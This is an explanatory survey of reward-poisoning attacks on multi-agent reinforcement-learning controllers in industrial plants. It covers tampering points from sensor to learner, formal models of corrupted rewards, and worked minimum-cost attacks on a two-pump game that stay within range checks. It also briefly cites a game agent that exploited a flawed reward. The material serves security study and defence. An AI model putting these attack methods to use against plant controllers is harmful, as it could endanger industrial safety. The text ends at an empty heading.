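# Corrupted reward signals in multi-agent reinforcement learning for industrial IoT: attacks and defences

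## How learning controllers in industry get their reward, and where it can be altered

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. Engineers have begun to use the method to run parts of gas plants and chemical works, sometimes with several learning programs in one installation. The reward there depends largely on sensor readings, so anyone who can alter the readings, or the reward itself, can change what the programs learn without changing their code.

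### The plant and its data

The industrial Internet of Things (industrial IoT) consists of the networked sensors, controllers and machines in factories, utilities and other infrastructure. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the lowest of three tiers. Its sensors measure temperature, pressure and vibration and send the readings on using protocols such as MQTT and OPC-UA. In the middle tier, edge computers close to the machines filter the readings and react quickly. In the top tier, cloud servers store most of the data and train models on it.

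A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives machinery in a plant. A data historian is a database of time-stamped plant readings, which may go back years. A learning controller usually sits above the PLCs. It picks a valve position or a target level, and a PLC carries out the choice. The learning controller's training data may come live from the PLCs or later from the historian.

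Many of these networks do little to protect readings in transit. As Chigullapally and colleagues point out, engineers designed the older control networks for isolated sites, without encryption or intrusion detection, and companies later connected them to ordinary IP networks. Operators also delay or skip software patches, because installing one often means halting the production line.

### Agents, policies and the two-pump game

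An agent is a program that learns by acting. At each step it observes something of the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. The agent tries to increase the return, which Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, define in the usual way as the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

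$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many agents also contain a critic, which estimates future reward. The learning rule makes an action more likely if it brings more than the critic estimated, and less likely if it brings less. A false reward therefore distorts the update for the action just taken and also shifts the critic's estimates, which distorts updates for later actions. Small errors can add up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, an extra 0.1 at every step raises the return by 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10.

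In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in a shared environment. The standard model is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, and a reward for each agent. Each agent's reward may depend on the actions of the others, which are changing their policies at the same time.

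The smallest useful case has a single state. Suppose two pumps feed the same water main, and each picks either schedule 1 (efficient) or schedule 2 (wasteful). In each cell below, pump A's reward comes first.

| | Pump B: schedule 1 | Pump B: schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump A: schedule 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Pump A: schedule 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If pump B runs schedule 1, pump A earns a reward of 3 from schedule 1 and 2 from schedule 2. If pump B runs schedule 2, pump A earns 1 from schedule 1 and 0 from schedule 2. Schedule 1 is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for pump B. Two competent learners that receive these rewards will settle on schedule 1 and earn 3 each. The game is easy to learn because neither pump has to predict what the other will do. An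 attacker who wants both pumps to waste energy has to overturn the margin of 1 for each pump.

### Where such controllers already run

The clearest deployed case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 the automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, the stage that cleans the raw gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions stayed in place. It reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. These are the supplier's own initial figures, released while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement does not describe the reward or how the agents share it.

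*Spatiotemporal Topology-Informed Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Multiprocess Collaborative Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, peer-reviewed, May 2026) also reports deployment in a salt-lake chemical process. Its headline gains of up to 171.9% over other multi-agent methods come from benchmark environments.

The best-known long-running case uses a single learned controller, so it is not MARL. The controller has run a purification tower at ENEOS Materials in Japan for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. The company's engineers built a simulator from plant data and had operators check the controller's advice for six months before it took over the valves. Fixed limits, alarms and interlocks remain active.

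Most multi-agent work is at an earlier stage. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained agents in simulation to collect finished parts from machines, then ran the policies on two physical robots in a 6 by 6 metre arena, not a working factory. The robots drove with their arms switched off, and a laptop simulated the two machines.

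Where an agent trains largely determines how an attacker can corrupt its reward. An agent that trains on a simulator gets its rewards from the simulator, so false readings in the live plant do not affect them, but errors in the plant data used to build the simulator can. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the controller no longer needs a reward, so reward corruption can affect it only if it is retrained. In online learning, the agent keeps learning while it acts, and an attacker can corrupt its reward at any time. Offline learning uses a fixed set of records, so an attacker would target those instead.

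### Who receives which reward

The simplest arrangement gives every agent the same reward. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *L2M-AID*, use it for a team of agents that defends an industrial network, which they tested by replaying recorded data from a water-treatment testbed. Their shared reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{security}} + 2.0\,R_{\text{process}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{cost}}$$

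The security term rewards stopping threats, the process term penalises pressures, temperatures and other readings that leave their safe bounds, and the cost term discourages needless actions and false alarms. All the agents learn from a single reward value, so a false value misleads all of them. An attacker who knows the weights can target the process term, because an error of a given size there changes the reward twice as much as one in the security term.

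With private rewards, each agent learns from its own score. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark for industrial control, gives separate rewards to one agent for a sorting machine and another for the presses, and trains them one after the other. A false reward here directly misleads only the agent that receives it, but the damage can spread. Suppose someone lowers pump A's reported reward from 3 to 1 when both pumps run schedule 1. If pump B runs schedule 1, pump A now gets a higher reported reward from schedule 2 (2 instead of 1), while schedule 1 remains pump B's best choice whatever pump A does. Pump A therefore settles on the wasteful schedule and pump B on the efficient one. Pump B's true reward falls from 3 to 1, although nobody altered its reward channel.

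Some systems need the agents to pursue a team goal without disclosing their rewards to each other, for instance because the machines belong to different companies. Consensus learning is a way to do that. Each agent $i$ holds the parameters $w_i$ of its own critic $V$ and corrects them after every step in proportion to its prediction error:

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V(s'; w_i) - V(s; w_i)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. The agent then sends its corrected parameters to its neighbours and replaces them with a weighted average of theirs and its own. In the simplest case, all agents use linear critics with the same inputs and step size, and the averaging weights give every agent equal total influence. The mean of all the parameters then moves exactly as a single critic would if it learned from the mean reward $(r_1 + \dots + r_n)/n$. The agents end up estimating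 the team's reward without revealing their own rewards.

Averaging dilutes an isolated fault, so in a team of ten, an error of 10 in one agent's reward moves the mean by 1. Averaging does not protect the team in this way against an agent that ignores its neighbours and keeps sending parameters of its own choosing. Researchers have proved that one such agent can steer the rest of the team.

Designers choose how agents train separately from how they share reward. For production systems, *Single Agent Reinforcement Learning in Multi Agent Production Environments* (2026) lists fully decentralised settings, central control, and a hybrid called centralised training with decentralised execution. In the hybrid, a central critic uses all the agents' observations to guide every policy during training, while each policy uses only its own agent's local observations. After training, the engineers discard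 the critic and each agent acts alone. Abdalwhab and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both train their agents this way. Training is a more valuable target for an attacker than execution, because a reward that corrupts the shared critic's estimates affects the whole team.

### One reward on its way from sensor to learner

Suppose both pumps run schedule 1 and pump A should receive a reward of 3, which a program computes from a flow meter and a power meter. Behzadan and Munir list the parts of a learning system that an attacker can target: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the agent's memory of past experience and the actuators. Their list covers one agent, so a plant with several agents on a network needs two more entries, the messages between agents and the timing.

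The first place where the reward can be altered is the sensor. If the power meter reads too high, the program computes a reward of 1 instead of 3, even though its calculation is correct. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from a destination. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal can make the vehicle receive wrong rewards and learn wrong routes without access to its software.

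Even if the meter works correctly, an attacker can alter its reading on the network between the PLC and the learner. Without a cryptographic check, the receiving computer cannot distinguish an altered value from a genuine one.

An attacker can also alter stored records. The historian keeps plant readings, and many agents keep their own list of past situations, actions and rewards, from which they draw samples to learn. The attacker can modify existing entries or inject new ones, a distinction made by Behzadan and Munir. An altered record can do more damage than an altered live reading because the agent may draw the same entry many times.

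The reward code turns readings into a score, so changing a single weight in it alters every later reward. If someone cut the process weight in Xu and colleagues' formula from 2.0 to 0.2, the agents would learn to give much less priority to keeping pressures safe. Checks on the sensor data would not detect the change, because the readings would still be accurate.

A peer's messages can affect what an agent learns when agents exchange critic parameters, as in consensus learning, or when one agent's reward includes a quantity that another agent reports. In the system of Abdalwhab and colleagues, for example, robots tell each other their positions and whether they are carrying a part, and exchange messages with the machines about which parts have been collected. The training reward includes a penalty for uncollected parts, which applies only to robots carrying nothing. If a team like this kept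 learning on the factory floor, a false count of waiting parts would directly alter that penalty.

Changes to the timing of rewards are easy to overlook because the values can stay the same. Suppose pump A alternates between schedules 1 and 2 while pump B stays on schedule 1, and the true rewards are 3, 2, 3, 2. If each reward arrives one step late, the learner credits the 3 to schedule 2 and the 2 to schedule 1, so the wasteful schedule appears better. If pump A chose its schedules at random, the same delay would erase the difference between them instead of reversing it.

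### What counts as a corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem its formal definition, which Behzadan and Munir later brought into their security framework. It has three parts. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is what the designers intend the agent to get in state $s$. The corruption function $C_s$ turns a true reward into whatever reaches the agent in that state. The observed reward is the result:

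$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

$C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged where nothing is wrong. In the altered pump game, it changes pump A's reward from 3 to 1 when both pumps run schedule 1 and does not alter any other reward. The agent learns from the observed reward $\hat R$, but the designers judge it by the true reward $\dot R$. Everitt and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, and note that a larger set of states can cover rewards that also depend on actions. In a Markov game, each agent has its own true reward and corruption function. A fixed function can model a badly calibrated meter. An attacker who is present during learning can change the corruption from one step to the next, so a model of that attack needs a function that can depend on time and past events.

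The effect of random errors that average to zero fades as the agent collects more data, but a corrupted reward can be wrong in the same direction every time. More data then only increases the agent's confidence in the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward always stays close to the true one, because the gap can be large in all their examples. They also proved that, without any assumption about the corruption, no agent is guaranteed to perform well.

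Their definition covers both faults and attacks. Reward poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the rewards from which agents learn. Three other problems look similar to control-room operators but need different remedies. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by the part of the learning system they target (state, action, model or reward), which helps to separate the first two.

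- With a false observation, the agent misjudges its situation. If a pump's controller reads a full tank as empty, it may apply a perfectly good policy to the wrong case. This can happen long after training has ended.
- With an overridden action, the agent picks schedule 1 and the machinery runs schedule 2. During training the agent then records the result of schedule 2 under the name of schedule 1, so its experience is false even though the reward is a true account of what the pump did.
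- With a badly written reward, nobody interferes at all. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again for points, losing every race. They count this as corruption as well, since the observed reward parts from the intended one. It is not poisoning, and an inspection of the data for tampering would find nothing.

A sensor that reports false values can corrupt both the observation and the reward. In the system of Xu and colleagues, the agents observe pressure and temperature, and the same kind of variable determines the process term of the reward. If the true pressure is dangerously high but the sensor reports a normal value, the agents observe a normal state and receive no penalty. Comparing the observation with the reward won't expose the error, because the two are consistent with each other. Detecting it requires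 an independent measurement or a physical model of what the pressure should be. Research that alters the reward but leaves the observations true therefore fits an attacker with access to the reward code, the reward message or the stored rewards better than one who has taken over a sensor.

### Knowledge, access, budget and aim

Behzadan and Munir distinguish an attacker's knowledge of the agent (including its learning algorithm, parameters and reward function) from knowledge of the environment (how the process responds to actions). An attack is white-box if the attacker knows enough about the agent to craft precise inputs, and black-box otherwise. Full knowledge of a plant is a strong assumption for an outsider, but less so for a contractor or someone who has spent months copying the plant's data. By Behzadan and Munir's definition, this copying is itself a passive attack because it disturbs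 nothing.

The points on the path that an attacker can alter depend on the attacker's access. An outsider on the network may be able to change messages but not the reward code, whereas someone with an account on the historian can change stored records but perhaps not current data. A compromised agent inside the team can send false parameters or choose harmful actions without tampering with the other agents' rewards.

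The attacker's budget can cap the size of each change, how often changes occur, or their sum. The attack cost is the total amount by which the attacker changes what the agents receive. Changing one reward from 3 to 1 has an attack cost of 2, and doing so a hundred times has an attack cost of 200. The budget may reflect what the attacker can physically reach, or the fear of setting off an anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when data or behaviour departs from a learned normal pattern. A low attack cost does not guarantee that an attack stays hidden, because one large change to a steady reading may stand out more than many small changes with a greater total. Xu and colleagues also warn that the regularity of industrial processes helps patient attackers imitate normal traffic.

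Some attackers only want the agents to perform badly or never settle on a policy. Others have a target policy, a joint behaviour that they want the agents to learn. In the two-pump game, the target might be schedule 2 for both pumps. The single change to pump A's reward would not achieve this, because pump A switches to schedule 2 only while pump B runs schedule 1, and pump B has no incentive to switch. To make schedule 2 dominant for both pumps, the attacker has to make it give each pump the higher reward whichever schedule the other runs.

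## Proofs about an outside attacker who changes stored or live rewards

When agents learn from stored records, an attacker can calculate the exact minimum change to the rewards needed to make schedule 2 dominant for both pumps. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this for Markov games with finitely many states, actions and steps. The attacker, who is not one of the agents, reads the whole dataset and rewrites rewards in it before any agent starts to learn, but leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged. Each agent then learns a policy independently from the states, everyone's actions and its own rewards.

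### The policy that the attacker installs

Wu and colleagues assume very little about how the agents reason, so their attacker aims for a strong result: the target action should be a dominant strategy for each agent. To state this for a game with several steps, they use the Q value. $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward that agent $i$ expects if the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$ now and all follow the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The policy $\pi$ is a strict Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium with margin $\iota$ if

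$$Q_i^{\pi}\big(s,(\pi_i(s),a_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; Q_i^{\pi}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

for every agent $i$, every step, every state $s$, every alternative action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other agents' actions. "Markov" means that each choice depends only on the current state and step. "Perfect" means that the inequality holds in every state, including states that the agents would never reach under $\pi$. The margin $\iota$ is a small positive number, which prevents ties.

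A game has at most one such policy, so the agents do not have to choose between equilibria. The attacker therefore needs to assume only that they will play this policy if it exists.

### The cheapest change to the records

Take a game with one state and one step, such as the pump game. Let $r_i^{0,(k)}$ be agent $i$'s original reward in record $k$, and $r_i^{\dagger,(k)}$ the reward that the attacker writes in its place. $R_i^\dagger(a)$ is the average of agent $i$'s altered rewards over all records with joint action $a$, and $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy. The attacker solves

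$$\min_{r^\dagger}\;\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\left|r_i^{\dagger,(k)}-r_i^{0,(k)}\right|$$

subject to

$$R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger,a_{-i})\;\ge\;R_i^\dagger(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota \quad\text{and}\quad -b\le r_i^{\dagger,(k)}\le b.$$

The attacker makes the smallest total change to the rewards that lets each agent's target action beat every alternative by at least $\iota$, whatever the other agents do, while keeping every reward within its permitted range. Finding these changes is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. In a game with several steps, an action also affects later rewards, so the calculation runs backwards from the last step. Wu and colleagues proved that the problem is still a linear program.

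For the two pumps, suppose that the dataset holds $N$ records of each of the four joint actions and that the target is schedule 2 for both. Each pump has two comparisons to reverse, one for each schedule that the other pump might run. Schedule 1 leads by 1 in every comparison, so the attacker must shift each by $1+\iota$ in all $N$ records. The cost is

$$2\times 2\times N(1+\iota)=4N(1+\iota),$$

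which comes to 440 for $N=100$ and $\iota=0.1$. One way to spend it is to lower both rewards from 3 to 1.9 when both pumps run schedule 1, and to raise both from 0 to 1.1 when both run schedule 2.

| Altered averages | Pump B: schedule 1 | Pump B: schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump A: schedule 1** | 1.9, 1.9 | 1, 2 |
| **Pump A: schedule 2** | 2, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |

Schedule 2 now leads by 0.1 everywhere, and every altered reward still lies between 0 and 3, so a range check would not detect the changes. Both pumps learn schedule 2. Their true combined reward falls from 6 to 0 at every step, while the attacker makes the changes, totalling 440, only once.

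The altered records raise each pump's estimated reward from schedule 2 to 1.1, but the real reward is 0. An engineer who tested the finished policy with a trustworthy reward would therefore notice the shortfall. The attack would escape detection in testing only if the attacker had also corrupted the reward used for the test.

### How uncertainty raises the price

Many offline learners treat an average as the centre of an interval of plausible values, whose radius $\rho$ shrinks as records accumulate. To mislead such learners, the attacker must raise the lower end of the target action's interval above the upper end of every alternative's interval, again by $\iota$. Each comparison then requires an extra change of $2\rho$ per record. With $\rho=0.1$, the total change for the pumps becomes $4\times100\times(1+0.2+0.1)=520$.

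A radius of 0.1 is generous to the attacker. Wu and colleagues give a standard formula,

$$\rho=2b\sqrt{\frac{\log(H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of joint actions and $\delta$ the accepted probability of error. If the pumps know only that rewards lie between −3 and 3, and accept a 5% chance of error, 100 records per joint action give a radius of about 1.26. The cost then rises to about 1,445. The attack is still possible, but an average change of 1.8 per stored reward, on a scale where true rewards run from 0 to 3, would be hard to hide.

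Uncertainty also builds up over time, because each Q value includes estimates for later steps. Wu and colleagues proved that the attack is possible whenever $\iota\le 2b-(H+1)\rho$ for every state and joint action. By their formula, about 19 records per joint action are enough for the one-step pump game. For a 24-step version of the game, the figure is nearly 4,900 per joint action at each step. The condition is only sufficient, so an attack on a smaller dataset might still work.

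### Missing records and separate attacks

The attacker can lower a recorded reward but cannot affect a joint action that is missing from the dataset. An optimistic agent might assign a high value to the missing joint action and so not treat the target as dominant. Wu and colleagues therefore require full coverage, meaning at least one record of every joint action in every state at every step. They proved that if even one is missing, the attack is impossible against some learners. Their theorem assumes the attacker cannot add records, so it does not cover someone who can inject new entries into a historian and could create the missing ones.

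The attacker could also ignore the interaction between agents and poison each one with a method for single-agent learning. Wu and colleagues use a game with the same rewards as the pumps' to show how this can lead to unnecessary reward changes. Suppose the attacker wants both pumps to run schedule 1. That schedule is already dominant, so no rewards need to change. A single-agent method drops the other pump's action from the records, which leaves rewards of 3 and 1 for schedule 1 and rewards of 2 and 0 for schedule 2. If pump B ran schedule 2 in nine-tenths of the records where pump A ran schedule 1, and schedule 1 in nine-tenths of the others, pump A's averages would be 1.2 for schedule 1 and 1.8 for schedule 2. The attacker would then change rewards to make schedule 1 look better, although it only looks worse because the method omits pump B's actions.

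The saving depends on the data. For the pumps, there is no saving when the target is schedule 2 and every joint action has the same number of records, because both methods have an attack cost of 440.

### What determines the cost in larger games

For any dataset that the attacker can poison at all, Wu and colleagues bound the minimum cost $C^*$ by

$$0\;\le\;C^*\;\le\;\overline N\,H\,|\mathcal S|\,n\,A^n\,2b,$$

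where $n$ is the number of agents, $A$ the number of actions per agent and $\overline N$ the largest number of records for any joint action in a state and step. The lower bound applies when the target is already dominant. The upper bound corresponds to moving every reward from one end of its range to the other. It gives 4,800 for the pumps with $b=3$, more than ten times the true figure.

Tighter bounds use the dominance gaps, the amounts by which the attacker must shift each comparison. In a one-step game, the cost is at least the sum of the gaps times the smallest record count and at most that sum times the largest count, apart from a minor correction where rewards hit the limits of their range. The pumps' gaps add up to 4.4 and all the counts are 100, so both bounds equal 440. In longer games, the cost is at most the sum of the separate steps' costs plus a correction, part of which grows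 with the radius $\rho$ and the square of the number of steps.

In the worst case, the cost grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wu and colleagues constructed datasets for which it is at least

$$\underline N\,H\,|\mathcal S|\,n\,A^{n-1}(2b+2\rho+\iota),$$

with $\underline N$ the smallest record count. The factor $A^{n-1}$ appears because a dominant action must win against every combination of the others' actions. Suppose ten pumps each preferred schedule 1 by a margin of 1 against all 512 combinations of the other nine. The attacker would have 5,120 comparisons to reverse, at a total cost of 563,200 with 100 records per joint action. That sounds prohibitive, but the dataset itself would contain 102,400 records. The cost per record would be 5.5, compared with 1.1 for two pumps. Most of the exponential growth comes from the full-coverage requirement, which makes the dataset so large.

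### A weaker target in zero-sum games

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own actions alone. It demands less than dominance, because each agent's action only has to be best against what the others actually do. Aiming for an equilibrium can therefore save the attacker money, but the game may have other equilibria. In the pump game, making schedule 2 for both pumps a Nash equilibrium requires reversing two comparisons and costs 220. Schedule 1 for both remains an equilibrium, and the pumps may well stay there. Reversing a third comparison removes that equilibrium and brings the total cost to 330. One pump then has a dominant action, and the other has to predict it.

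Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, solved this problem for two-player zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Poisoning succeeds exactly when the target is the only Nash equilibrium in every game that the agents might plausibly infer from the altered dataset.

This condition is manageable because, in a zero-sum game, a target without randomisation is the only equilibrium exactly when it is strict, meaning that either agent would lose by leaving it alone. If $R$ is agent 1's reward, the attacker can enforce this with a margin:

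$$R(a_1,\pi_2^\dagger)+\iota\;\le\;R(\pi^\dagger)\;\le\;R(\pi_1^\dagger,a_2)-\iota$$

for all other actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. These inequalities are linear, so a linear program again finds the attack. They involve only joint actions in which at least one agent follows the target, and the dataset needs to cover only those.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, records of only five of the nine action combinations are enough to make both players choose rock. Wu and colleagues did this at an attack cost of 2.02, while the dominant-strategy attack was impossible because the other four combinations were missing. They also generated random datasets for matching pennies, a two-action game, that covered every combination. In the largest, the new attack had an average cost of 99.47, compared with 198.38 for the dominant-strategy attack.

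The attacker generally cannot install a policy that randomises between actions, because small changes in the estimated rewards change the equilibrium probabilities. Different plausible games therefore have different equilibria.

The theory covers two agents with exactly opposed interests, such as a network defender and an intruder, but not controllers that share a production goal. A game between such controllers can have other equilibria besides a strict one, as in the pump example.

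### Changing rewards while the agents learn

An attacker on live data faces a different cost structure. The agents keep producing new rewards, so any change that the attacker has to repeat forever becomes expensive. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who sits between the agents and their environment, sees all states, actions and rewards, and can replace both actions and rewards. They measure an attack over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps by two sums:

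$$\text{Cost}=\sum_{k,h,i}\Big(\mathbb 1(\tilde a_{i,h}^k\ne a_{i,h}^k)+|\tilde r_{i,h}^k-r_{i,h}^k|\Big),\qquad \text{Loss}=\sum_{k,h,i}\mathbb 1\big(a_{i,h}^k\ne\pi_{i,h}^\dagger\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and a tilde marks a value that the attacker may have replaced. The attack cost adds 1 for every replaced action and the size of every reward change. The attack loss is the number of times an agent does not choose its target action. An attack is successful if its loss grows more slowly than the total number of steps $T=KH$, and a successful attack is efficient if its cost does too.

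Agents under a successful attack follow the target policy almost all the time. An efficient attacker must therefore change rewards only when agents deviate from it. This restriction makes some target policies unreachable.

The original two-pump game has such a target. Suppose the attacker must keep every reported reward between 0 and 3. When both pumps run schedule 2, each earns a true reward of 0. If pump A tries schedule 1, the attacker can report nothing worse than 0, so the two schedules tie and pump A has no reason to return to schedule 2. To break the tie, the attacker has to raise the reported reward for the target, say to 0.1 per pump, for as long as the pumps keep learning. This changes the rewards by a total of 0.2 per step, or 2,000 after 10,000 steps, and the total grows without limit.

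The attack is inefficient by Liu and Lai's definition, but that is little reassurance to a plant's owner, because an attacker with lasting access to the reward code may not mind changing the rewards slightly at every step.

Liu and Lai prove the limit on reward-only attacks with a two-step game in which all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two agents can each cooperate or defect, and the attacker wants both to defect every time. In the starting state, joint defection gives each agent 0.2. The game then moves with probability 0.9 to a state where the reward for joint defection is 0.1, and otherwise to one where it is 0.9. Any other opening reverses these odds. If both agents defect in the second step, each agent's expected reward there is 0.18 after joint defection in the first step and 0.82 after any other opening. To make a deviation in the first step unattractive without changing the rewards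 for joint defection, the attacker would have to report −0.44 for it, which is outside the permitted range. Liu and Lai show that even with small changes in the second step, the attacker must add at least 0.28 to the opening reward for joint defection in nearly every episode.

Without limits on the reported rewards, a reward-only attack always works, because the attacker can make deviations look arbitrarily bad. Liu and Lai note that such extreme rewards are easy to detect.

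Attacks that only replace actions have a similar weakness, because the attacker can exchange one real outcome only for another. If the target gives the agents the lowest reward in the game, no replacement can make deviation look worse than the target.

### When live attacks succeed

Each single-method attack works under a condition on the target. The bounds below use $m$ for the number of agents and $\mathcal R(T)$ for a limit on each agent's regret, which is the extra reward the agent could have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what the others did. These bounds all require learners whose regret grows more slowly than $T$.

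| What the attacker changes | Main condition on the target | Expected loss at most | Expected cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | In every state and step, some joint action is worse than the target for all agents | $2m^2\mathcal R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ | $2m^3\mathcal R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| Rewards only | The target's reward is large compared with the spread of all rewards | $m\mathcal R(T)/\eta$ | $m^2\mathcal R(T)/\eta$ |
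| Both | The target gives every agent a positive reward | $m\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ | $2m\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ |

In the action-only attack, the attacker changes nothing if all the agents choose their target actions. Otherwise, it randomly executes either the target joint action or one that is worse for everyone. With two agents, the target joint action is executed with probability 1/2 if neither agent chose its target action and 3/4 if one did. Each agent therefore does better by switching to its target action. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the target and the worse joint action. The bounds in the table also require the gap at each step to be at least the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps, which rules out many long tasks.

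The reward-only attack requires, for some $\eta>0$,

$$R_{i,h}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\;\ge\;\eta+(H-h)\,\Delta_R,$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest mean reward in the game. The attacker needs this room to push down the immediate reward of a deviation far enough to outweigh anything the agent might gain later. In an episode of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the condition forces all mean rewards to lie within one-ninth of each other. Liu and Lai themselves say that their conditions may be strict and may not always hold in practice.

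The mixed attack avoids these restrictions. If an agent picks its target action, the attacker does nothing. If it picks another action, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The environment then behaves the same way whatever the agents choose, and an agent that deviates only loses its reward. The attacker does not need to know how the environment works or which algorithm the agents use. In the published version of the paper, Liu and Lai assume only that the target involves no randomisation and gives every agent a positive reward. $R_{\min}$ in the table is the smallest such reward.

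The original pumps fail this requirement because schedule 2 earns them 0. Adding 1 to every pump reward and dividing the result by 4 keeps the pumps' preferences the same, but joint schedule 2 now pays 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is then at most $8\,\mathcal R(T)$ and the cost at most $16\,\mathcal R(T)$. With a regret of 1,000 over a million steps, the pumps would on average stray from the target in at most 8,000 of their two million choices. The bounds for a live attacker depend on how far the target's reward lies above the lowest value the attacker can report without raising suspicion.

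Liu and Lai also treat an attacker who has a goal of their own but does not know which joint policy serves it best. This attacker first explores, overriding every action and reporting a reward of 1 to every agent, and then launches the mixed attack. Against V-learning, a decentralised algorithm for Markov games, the attack cost and loss over $K$ episodes grow in proportion to $K^{2/3}$ if the exploration lasts $K^{2/3}$ episodes. In the ten million episodes that Liu and Lai simulated, exploration would last about 46,000 episodes, and operators would almost certainly notice that the attacker was controlling every machine and every reward was at its maximum.

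In those simulations, the mixed attack on V-learning agents behaved as the theorems predict. The single-method attacks succeeded efficiently when their conditions held, but their cost and loss grew in proportion to time in the cooperate-and-defect game. The games were tiny, with at most three agents and eight states.

The mixed attack is an odd choice in a factory, because an attacker who can override every actuator can already run the wasteful schedule without teaching it to the agents. But teaching them lets the attacker intervene less and less while the behaviour persists, and the behaviour may outlast the attacker's access if learning stops.

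### Steering one agent through another's behaviour

An attacker without access to any reward channel may still control what another agent does. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study a victim that learns alongside a peer. The attacker changes the peer's policy during the victim's training so that the victim's best response is the policy the attacker wants. The victim's rewards are all genuine. Attack cost here is the distance between the peer's altered and normal policies, so it is not comparable with the costs above.

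The simplest example shows how limited an attacker is when it controls only the peer's actions. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer's action (a or b), $r$ for doing nothing, and 0 for a mismatch. The peer normally plays a. To make the victim do nothing, the attacker can have the peer choose at random, but the victim can still match it at least half the time. The attack therefore needs $r\ge 0.5+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin by which doing nothing must beat matching. An attacker who can change the rewards could instead raise $r$ to $1+\epsilon$.

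The two pumps resist the attack completely. Schedule 1 is dominant for pump B, so nothing pump A does can make schedule 2 the better choice. A dominant action protects an agent against a badly behaved peer, but not against altered rewards.

For larger problems, Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an attack exists at all is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Poisoning with unlimited reward changes, by contrast, is always possible. They also proved a lower bound on the attack's cost:

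$$\text{Cost}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar\chi_0\rVert_\infty}{\lVert R_2\rVert_\infty+\gamma\lVert V\rVert_\infty}.$$

The numerator measures how much the victim would lose by following the target policy while the peer behaves normally. The denominator contains the largest reward and the largest long-term value that the victim can receive. A target that is very unattractive to the victim therefore requires a large change in the peer's behaviour. The upper bound holds only if the victim visits every state under the target policy and the peer does not affect how the state changes.

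NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the researchers still found attacks in simulation. In one test, the victim managed a warehouse's stock, and the attacker controlled demand to teach the victim to buy up to a fixed stock level. The attack became harder, and eventually their algorithm could not carry it out, as the victim's learning became less exact or the attacker's influence over the peer weakened. A plant whose controllers train against customers, suppliers or another company's machines could face such an attack even if it protected its own data perfectly. A separate body of theory covers attacks in which a participant sends false information to a learning team.

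### Which tasks can be poisoned cheaply

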